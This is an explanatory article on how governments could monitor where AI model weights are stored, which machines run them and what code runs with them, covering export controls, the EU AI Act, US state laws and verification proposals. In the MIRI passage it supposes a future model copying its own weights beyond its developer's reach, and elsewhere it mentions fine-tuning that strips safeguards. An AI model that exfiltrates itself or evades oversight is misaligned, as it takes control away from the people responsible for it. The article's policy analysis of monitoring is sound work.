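# Government monitoring of where AI models are stored and what code runs with them after training

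## What happens to a model after training, and what a government could ask to see

After training, an AI model is a set of files. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run, copy or alter the model, or connect it to other software. Laws on the most capable models mostly tie their requirements to the training run, which needs so much computing power that only a few companies can afford one. Some researchers now propose that governments also monitor where a dangerous model's files are, which machines run them and what software works with them. Critics doubt that such monitoring would work, or object to the information it would expose.

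### From the training run to the download page

The models behind products such as ChatGPT are networks of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for use, for example by rewarding good answers.

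When training ends, the developer has the model's weights, saved in one or more files. A model with 120 billion weights stored at half a byte each takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The largest commercial models are bigger, but they are copied the same way.

The developer copies the weights from storage to serving clusters, which are groups of linked machines in one or more data centres. The machines load the weights into their chips' memory and can then run the trained model to produce output, which is called inference. Engineers call any such job, whether training a model or serving one, a workload. A popular model exists in many copies at once, some on disks and some in chip memory, and the number changes with demand.

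On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. Scaffolding is the software around it that supplies instructions, memory and tools such as a web browser, and calls the model repeatedly, feeding back the results of earlier steps. With enough scaffolding, the model becomes an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision.

A model's first users are often the developer's own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. Such systems often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public versions. For example, companies do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request.

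Outside customers usually reach the model through an API, the interface that carries requests from their software to the provider's machines and returns the answers. The weights stay with the provider. The customer's local code sends the requests and acts on the answers, and it may be a ten-line script or a scaffold more elaborate than anything the developer has written. A customer may also pay for fine-tuning, which produces a new version of the weights by training the model further on a small amount of extra data.

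Some developers go further and release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. In August 2025 OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), both were available at once on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and through Microsoft's cloud service. The developer keeps no log of what a downloaded copy does and cannot switch it off.

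### Four things to monitor, and who can see them

To follow a model through these steps, a government could ask where its weights are stored, which machines run them, what code runs on those machines, and what code API customers run locally. Today, different people can see each of these.

| Object | Developer | Cloud company | API customer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage place of the weights | Its own copies, but not downloaded or stolen ones | Who rents which storage and in which region, but not as a rule what the files are | Nothing | Mainly what developers disclose, plus public download pages |
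| Machines running the model | Those it owns or rents | Its own chips, their hours of use and who pays | At most a region | Mainly what companies disclose |
| Code on those machines | All of it, where the developer runs the service | Its own serving software; little of what a tenant runs on rented machines | Only what the provider documents | No direct view |
| Customers' local code | The requests it sends, not the program | The same, if it serves the model | All of it | No direct view |

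Kwon and Casper explain why the last column contains so little. Regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them, because these models don't generate the evidence outside company control that public products do, such as user reports, press coverage and tests by outside researchers. Under the AI reporting laws now in force, officials mostly get summaries that the companies write, whereas American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

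Cloud companies already hold much of the information about machines because they bill for their use. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal under which these companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without opening the customer's data or code. A know-your-customer check, a duty borrowed from banking to establish who a customer is before providing a service, would attach a name to the total. Location is harder to determine when the customer buys a model's answers through an API instead of renting machines. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, notes that API providers' records show the region that admitted and routed a request, but not which hardware processed it.

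How much a cloud company could learn about the code running with a model depends on what the company sells. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares two arrangements. If the cloud company runs the model for its customers, an automated filter could scan usage and keep logs only when it detects signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. If the customer rents bare hardware and runs the model themselves, the same scrutiny might have to wait for advances in confidential computing, techniques for processing data that the machine's owner cannot read. Even then, Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the required scale would be legal or commercially viable.

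Confidential computing relies on the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that shields code and data from whoever operates the machine. The hardware can also sign a statement about which software it loaded, called an attestation. Proposals for checking AI workloads usually assume an operator, who runs the machines and declares what they do, and an inspector, who tests the declaration. Evidence can also come from network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a scheme in which the inspector takes short fingerprints of all traffic in and out of a data centre, and the operator must later show that the declared workloads account for it. A fingerprint of this type is called a hash commitment when it is handed over in advance so that any later change to the data can be detected, and it does not reveal the data.

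Outsiders know least about local code. API providers count the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in every request, link the count to an account, and keep some content for a while. Ansari reports that OpenAI holds its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google for 90 under its standard terms, though OpenAI has agreed to retain nothing for some customers. These logs contain the instructions and tool results that the customer's program sent, but not what the program did with the answer or whether it sent the next step to another company's model. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list access to downstream user logs as an unsolved problem, along with classifying workloads and verifying where chips are. They also warn that tools for monitoring hardware could be used to surveil people who use it for legitimate purposes.

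### Why attention moved past training

Governments have reason to monitor models after training because the same weights can do more or less depending on what people add afterwards. Measuring the training run and testing the result would be enough only if training fixed what a model could do. Yet the thresholds in the main legal regimes are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training and, as Ansari observes, don't cover inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

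Scaffolding is one such addition. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools including a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the program's makers. Goemans and colleagues stress that scaffolding is cheap compared with training, and that a scaffold spreads freely once someone has published how to build it. Their example of misuse is a scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025.

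Testing a model alone may miss what it can do with a scaffold, even if the developer has tried to train the scaffold's benefit into the model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) reports that models trained on the records of a scaffolded model of the same class still did significantly worse than the scaffolded model. The paper also gives a proof based on the number of successive steps a system can take. A single pass through a network has a fixed number of layers, and therefore a fixed number of steps, while a scaffold that carries notes from one call to the next can take as many steps as the problem needs. For example, a scaffold can decide whether a route connects two points in a large map of one-way streets, even if each call looks up only one entry. If a widely believed conjecture of complexity theory (NL ⊄ TC⁰) holds,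 no single pass of fixed depth can do this for maps of every size. This limit does not apply to a model that writes out long reasoning, because it also makes many passes.

Longer reasoning is a second addition. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger token budgets than test designers normally allow. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose by a similar amount between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. The extra budget added only about 0.3 points on a software engineering test and a medical one. Results varied widely around these averages, and the mathematics sample had only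 12 problems. A task also counted as solved if any of the model's submissions was right, so repeated guessing explains part of the gain. The cybersecurity result is harder to dismiss. All ten models tested on 71 hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, often with very little computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI simulated what an attacker might do by making versions that no longer refused requests in sensitive fields.

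Training compute still predicts a good deal about what a model can do. Ansari concludes that it no longer determines capability at the frontier, which is right if "determines" means "fixes". *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest scores that models reach after post-training for a given amount of training compute, and finds that these scores rise consistently with compute. Goemans and colleagues concede that the best-known scaffolds, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually do better at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks. Additions such as scaffolds seem to multiply what training provides more than they replace it, so a training compute threshold is a useful first filter but a poor final measure of danger.

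### What counts as a dangerous model

Nobody proposes to track every model, so each plan needs a rule for picking out the dangerous ones. Proposals and laws rely on a threshold of training compute, a test result, or an official's decision. The EU's AI Act uses all three. Article 51 covers a model if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it has them, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Caputo expects this presumption to settle most cases in practice, because it is the only part of the rule with a clear cutoff.

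A compute threshold is simple to apply, and raising it reduces the number of models covered. The US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 set its threshold for models at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A separate threshold for data centres able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second would have covered large sites regardless of which models they ran. Small models can fall outside both thresholds. Goemans and colleagues cite an open-weight model with about 4 billion weights that matched a larger reasoning model from OpenAI once it had a better method of using compute at inference. A model of that size can run on an ordinary laptop.

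A rule based on evaluations could cover a small model like that, and would then apply to every laptop holding a copy. Which models it covered would also depend on how hard the testers tried. A model that passes as safe when tested with 1 million tokens may fail with 10 million, or with a scaffold that someone invents a year later. Goemans and colleagues describe how developers are therefore starting to ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. The number of models covered would then depend on the attacker assumed.

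Official designation can be the narrowest rule and the hardest for outsiders to assess. Under Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". The scheme is voluntary. CBS News reported in September that the administration had finalised the details in August without releasing them (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, Conner still listed which models the scheme covers as an unknown (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

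Under any of these rules, the number of machines to monitor depends on how far copies of the model have spread. A designated model used only internally may occupy a few clusters that its developer can list quickly. The same model behind an API may run in several countries and on more than one company's cloud, and after an open release no one can list every machine that runs it. If the rule covers the model together with its scaffolding, it also covers the customers' own computers.

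People hold four main views on how much of this governments should see. Some want governments to monitor machines and workloads directly, and others want cloud providers to do the monitoring and report to the state. A third group would oversee the developer as an organisation instead of its machines, and a fourth rejects government monitoring of models and code altogether. They disagree about whether anyone can locate every copy of a dangerous model, whether an outsider can identify the code a machine is running, what it would mean to make customers report their local code, and how much privacy would remain.

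## What the law lets governments see today

The United States, the European Union and a few American states already collect some information about AI models after training. Export officials learn who buys advanced chips and who rents them abroad. Safety regulators receive documents that developers write about their own models. For a short time the US government also asked who held the weights of the most powerful models and where the largest computing clusters were, but it no longer does.

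### American rules that came and went

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under Section 4.2, the Commerce Department had to require reports from companies using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. A company developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report its training plans, the results of its safety tests, who owned and possessed the weights, and how it protected them. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired, built or held a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

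These reports covered two of the four objects of monitoring, each only in part. A developer could comply by naming itself as the holder of the weights, without listing the data centres that stored copies. A cluster's owner had to report its location and capacity, but not the models that ran there. The order's threshold for clusters was also very high, at 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so reaching the threshold took about 100,000 H100s in one place. Hardly any data centre was that large in 2023.

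The order also asked for advice on open-weight models. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government build its capacity to monitor the risks of such models but not restrict them for now. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule to collect the developers' and cluster owners' reports every quarter. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

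A week earlier, the Biden administration had tried to control the weights themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, to the list of goods and technology that need an export licence. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered weights from training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and left out open-weight models.

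A licence application names the recipient and the destination, so officials would have learned where some exported copies were going, but nothing about copies that stayed in the United States. Exceptions for companies from allied countries would have further reduced the number of applications. The control never took effect in practice. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in January 2026 that the text was still in the regulations. BIS removed it, along with ECCN 4E091, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

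Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had shown that it could restrict a model without that entry. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's foreign staff. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the legal basis as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. The government feared that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's hacking abilities.

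Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality, which suggests that many could not cut off only the users such an order covers. The department withdrew the restrictions 18 days later, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026). The episode gave officials control over access to a model but no new information about where it was stored or what code ran with it.

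### Chips sold to China

Most of what American officials can see today comes from export controls on chips. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has decided case by case on applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to customers in China and Macau. Before then, its policy was to presume refusal. Several conditions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) concern what happens to the chips after the sale.

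The Chinese buyer tells the American exporter how it will check its customers and how it protects the building. If it plans to rent out the chips, it must also name the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including companies whose ultimate parent is there. The exporter sends all this to BIS with the licence application and confirms that no military or military-intelligence user will have remote access. BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year, so officials can look at each one.

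If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. They must also keep prohibited users from gaining remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. Taken literally, the limit on transfers would stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights it had trained on rented H200s, because the application would not have disclosed everyone who might download them. However, the rule does not mention open-weight models.

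All of this depends heavily on the buyer's promises. BIS receives a list of permitted users, but no record of where the weights are. It intends to check the certifications' accuracy routinely, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but its officers cannot inspect a data centre in China at will. An independent American laboratory also tests the speed and memory of sample chips from each shipment before export, but officials cannot learn from these tests how the chips are later used.

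### Chips rented outside the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, BIS reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign branch, wherever the branch is. But the same company could still rent those chips from somebody else's data centre in a third country.

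The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, narrows this gap. It requires a supplier to get a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. American export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier cannot avoid the licence requirement by not asking how the chips will be used.

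An operator also needs a licence if its data centre's chips were bought for other customers and it later starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Operators that already provided such services when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. The regulations work out a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

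1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer and faster B200s. The abandoned diffusion rule required some buyers in allied countries to certify that they would not pass chips on, even by renting them out. According to a summary on JD Supra, the certificate had to go to BIS before export only if the planned shipments exceeded 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

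A cluster of 760 H100s is small for training but large for inference. At 40 per cent of its top speed on 16-bit numbers, it would need about a year to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's presumption begins, and more than ten years for 10²⁶. But each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a 60-gigabyte model like the one described earlier, so a customer just below the threshold could run about 750 copies at once. BIS gives training as the main reason for the rule, although it also mentions running advanced models for military and intelligence work.

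Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between their own connected sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources and balance workloads as one unit. A customer could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators.

To comply, operators must find out where a customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and whether anyone from an arms-embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. They also have to add up the computing power they supply to such customers. These checks come closest to covering the code on the machines when an operator relies on the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or posts to show, because the operator then has to know something about the customer's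 workload.

BIS learns the result mainly when an operator or supplier applies for a licence. Operators do not need to apply if they have no customers from the listed countries or stay below the threshold. BIS also gets some information from another part of the rule, which requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files reports on the shipments. The rule may still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rental deals contestable.

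### Chips rented inside the United States

The November rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A chip that an American company installs in the United States does not cross a border, so a different set of rules covers who rents it.

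Trump began work on those rules in January 2021 with Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Biden's 2023 executive order added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. In January 2024 the department proposed a regulation covering both. Cloud companies would have run know-your-customer checks on foreign account holders, made their foreign resellers do the same, and reported the training runs to the department. The proposal was not yet final when Biden left office a year later. Its AI reports would have covered only training, so a foreign customer who only ran a finished model would have appeared just in the identity records.

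Congress has considered a more direct solution. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence for remote access itself, as it can for a shipment. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data centre company Introl, reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22. A House vote alone gives BIS no new power, and the bureau based its November rule on its existing power over the movement and use of the chips. The bill would give controls on remote access a firmer legal basis and could extend them to data centres on American soil. Like the Chip Security Act, a bill on checking the location of exported chips, it is about hardware and would not require anybody to report which models the hardware runs.

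### The EU's power to ask and to test

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators supervise the company that provides a model, regardless of who owns the chips. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 the Commission can demand the documents a provider has to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The documents describe the model's architecture and number of weights, the computing power used in training, and how the provider distributes the model. For models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, they also describe, where applicable, how the software components around the model fit together. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline. A provider that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks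 a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office test a model itself if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult a board of member state representatives, and outside experts can be brought in. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

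An API lets testers do what any customer can. They could give the model a new scaffold or a much larger token budget and find abilities that the developer's tests missed. Source code would show them how the provider's own software works, which goes further than anything in the American export rules. But officials would need evidence from the machines to establish that the code the provider handed over was the same code running in a particular data centre.

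Article 55 obliges providers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and to report serious incidents. The details are in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories agree to keep an internal register of all devices and locations that store the weights of unreleased models, or to achieve equivalent security another way. They also have five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights. The company keeps the register, but Article 91 seems to let the Commission request it. If so, the Commission could obtain something close to a list of where a developer keeps an unreleased model. The list would not include copies that people downloaded after an open release or that a thief made.

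The EU AI Act is harder to apply to models that a developer uses only internally. Its duties cover models on the EU market, and its recitals exclude a model used purely for internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research and testing before release. A developer could therefore dispute a request about a model it had never offered to anyone.

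API customers do not become providers of the model merely by writing software around it, but the Act still covers some of their code. If a customer builds a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, Article 74 lets national authorities see its source code once the duties for such systems apply. The authorities must first have exhausted tests and documents or found them insufficient. The article covers systems according to the field in which people use them, so a scaffold for finding software flaws could fall outside it even if it used the most capable model available.

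### What American states require of developers

In the United States, developers' legal duties to report on their models come mainly from the states, because Biden's order is no longer in force and the testing scheme under Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

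These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or their own staff. The framework describes security practices in general terms, and readers do not learn where the weights are stored.

SB 53 also covers a developer's internal use of its own models. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks. The office therefore learns about risks from unreleased models, which the EU's rules do not clearly guarantee. But it relies on the developer's own summary and has no power to test the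 models itself, like the one in Article 92.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that found a copy of its best model on a foreign server would not have to report this as a theft unless somebody had already been hurt. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

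New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

### Who must report what to whom

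The table lists the main duties by object. Advocates of monitoring want to know several things that nobody has to report.

| Object | Who reports | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage place of the weights | Large developers | The public, under California's law | How they protect unreleased weights, but not where they are |
| | Developers | California; New York from 2027 | Safety incidents; in California, thefts of weights only if they cause death or injury |
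| | Providers of models on the EU market | European Commission | Serious incidents; further information on request, possibly including a register of storage places |
| | Exporters of H200-class chips to China | BIS | Assurances about who may receive weights trained on the chips |
| | Holders of downloaded or stolen copies | Nobody | Nothing |
| Machines running the model | Exporters of H200-class chips to China | BIS | The buyer's remote users from eight listed places |
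| | Overseas data centres serving companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau above the threshold | BIS | A licence application |
| | Everyone else | Nobody, as a rule | Nothing about which machines run which model |
| Code on those machines | Providers of models on the EU market | European Commission | Documents, model access or source code, on request |
| | Companies that rent machines and run a model themselves | Nobody, as a rule | Nothing |
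| Customers' local code | Builders of high-risk systems in the EU | National authorities | Source code, on request and as a last resort, once the duties apply |
| | All other API customers | Nobody | Nothing |

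## The case for direct government monitoring of machines and workloads

No government can currently find out where every copy of a powerful model is or what each copy is doing. Supporters of direct monitoring think this will be unacceptable once a model is dangerous enough that a single unnoticed copy could do great harm. They want inspectors to check machines and workloads directly instead of relying on companies' reports.

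The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation concerned with smarter-than-human AI, holds the strongest form of this view. In a letter to the US Commerce Department about open-weight models, MIRI (2024) conceded that the systems of the time probably could not cause a catastrophe. But it argued that scaffolding or fine-tuning may bring out dangerous abilities after a developer has released the weights and can no longer take them back. A future model might also copy its own weights to a place where its developer cannot monitor it, which AI companies call self-exfiltration.

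On this view, a government needs a complete list of model copies. For most kinds of dangerous goods, an inspectorate that found 99 per cent would be doing well, but if any one copy of a model can cause a disaster, the missing 1 per cent matters as much as the rest.

### From training runs to running copies

The first technical proposals dealt with training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a government could check that nobody had used large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run. Permitted and forbidden runs use the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data, so inspectors have to examine the workload as well as the facility. Shavit compares this with uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer in a different configuration, material for bombs.

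Under the proposal, a chip's firmware (the basic software that controls it) would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data, settings and checkpoints (versions of the weights saved during training). Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and, together with the developer, check that the recorded training would have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track new chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

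Sampling works because a large training run leaves traces on many chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If each of those has saved a snapshot, an inspector who examines 300 chips at random will very probably find at least one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the company instead runs one forbidden copy of a finished model that fits on a single chip, the same inspection has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including that chip.

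Shavit's proposal was meant to stop anyone from creating the most dangerous models. It did not try to prevent someone from copying the weights from an illegal training run undetected and using them on consumer graphics cards. To enforce rules against that through hardware, governments would have to police personal computers, which Shavit called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

Later reports also covered models after training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) still deals mostly with training, but it sets two conditions for monitoring inference. The inspector must know about every running copy of a model, and every known copy must be under the agreed oversight.

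In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give deployment as much weight as training. An operator would declare what its chips had done. Inspectors would check that the declared models and outputs were genuine and met the rules, that the declarations accounted for all the computing in known data centres, and that there were no hidden data centres. The rules could require regular tests of models in use and a halt to large-scale deployment of any model that poses unmanageable risks. The evidence would come from the chips' own security features, devices on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

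Baker and colleagues cover only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when it runs on fewer. A small deployment needs few people, so a whistleblower is less likely to come forward, and its electricity use could fall within the meters' margin of error. They think only the chip features and network devices might detect it. Their plan is better suited to catching mass use of an unapproved model than to finding the single copy that worries MIRI.

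### Keeping the weights in a few places

Since copies of a model are so hard to find, a government could try to stop them from spreading. Scher and Thiergart consider this the most promising way to monitor all use of a model. The weights would stay under close watch in the data centre where the developer trained them, or in a small number of others. Scher and Thiergart rate the method's feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to five years to develop.

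MIRI's letter to the Commerce Department explains why model weights are safer when stored in fewer places. Each site can have stronger protection, fewer people have lawful access to the weights, and thieves have fewer points to attack. Suppose every site had an independent 1 per cent chance each year of leaking a copy. A developer with three sites would have about a 3 per cent chance of at least one leak that year, and a developer with fifty sites about 40 per cent.

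Customers anywhere could still use a confined model through an API, but the developer could not publish the weights or install them on a customer's own machines. The developer would also have to serve everyone from the approved sites, even if it had cheaper or faster machines elsewhere.

Security measures that confine model weights to a site have to work even against the people who run it. Under a treaty, a developer or its government might want to smuggle a copy out, whereas ordinary security assumes that the developer wants to keep the weights in. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that inspectors would have to monitor the security measures continuously.

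Scher and Thiergart also consider ways to control copies outside the approved sites. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could read them, but those chips might not withstand an attack by a state. It could also keep one layer of the network at a central site, so that no copy would work without contacting that site, but this fails if somebody can reconstruct the layer. Governments could also restrict nearly all the world's AI chips to running approved models, which Scher and Thiergart think would probably be infeasible for a model that runs on consumer hardware. Confining weights to approved sites does not control copies that the public has already downloaded.

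### Sample rules for a monitored model

Inspectors also need rules to check against. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) gives a sample list that the United States, China and others might agree on. This table shows the whole list except for regular safety summits and a requirement that people can follow a model's written reasoning.

| Rule | What the developer or operator does | What the government receives |
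|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Reports its AI systems, meaning models and their scaffolding, during and after training | Notice that each system exists |
| Commitments | Makes a fingerprint of every checkpoint, the training data used along the way, every scaffold and anything else used to run the model | Hash commitments, but not the files |
| Approval before deployment | Waits for approval before using a system, even internally | Possibly the results of a standard set of tests |
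| Banned uses | Keeps the system from being used for anything on the list | The outcome of checks on a sample of workloads, with a pointer to the data if something looks wrong |

With the commitments on record, a developer could not later pass off a less dangerous version of a model to inspectors as the original. But a fingerprint identifies only one exact file. Even slight fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, so every new version would need its own commitment, and a stolen copy that a thief had altered would match nothing on record.

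The approval rule departs furthest from current law. California gets summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, but doesn't decide whether that use may begin. Under Cankaya's rule, staff could not use a new system until it was on an approved list. Read literally, the rule would also require approval for a new scaffold around an approved model, perhaps even one written by an API customer. Programmers may change a scaffold several times a day, and each new version could need approval.

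The banned uses might include covert influence campaigns, fraud, ransom demands, and helping unapproved users with high-risk work related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Enforcing the last ban would also require someone to keep a list of approved users. To check for banned uses, a sealed set of machines inside the data centre would re-run a random sample of recorded workloads and screen the contents. Customers' data would stay in the building, and if the screening found nothing wrong, the government might receive only the fingerprints of the sampled records.

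The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing, its division between training and inference, and the location of the hardware among the things that inspectors can verify now or in the near future. Cankaya argues that inspectors can learn little from computing totals about whether an operator has followed the sample rules. A cluster that answers customers' questions may perform the same number of operations as one that writes extortion emails. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass through a model. Collecting that evidence would be much harder than adding up computing power. The hardest violation to catch is the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose, and a system that could detect it should also detect unapproved models and hidden training.

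The total number of operations can be ambiguous even for training. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so in an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who saw only the total could not tell whether the extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations were harmless repetition or a second, secret run.

Cankaya asked readers whether evidence on every pass was too ambitious. A reply to *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* on the forum LessWrong proposed building an early-warning system mainly on rough classification of workloads, since a warning does not need to prove what a workload was. That seems reasonable for large training runs, but it would not help much with the banned uses, because a model doing forbidden work can look the same from outside as one doing permitted work.

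### A treaty to prevent the next model

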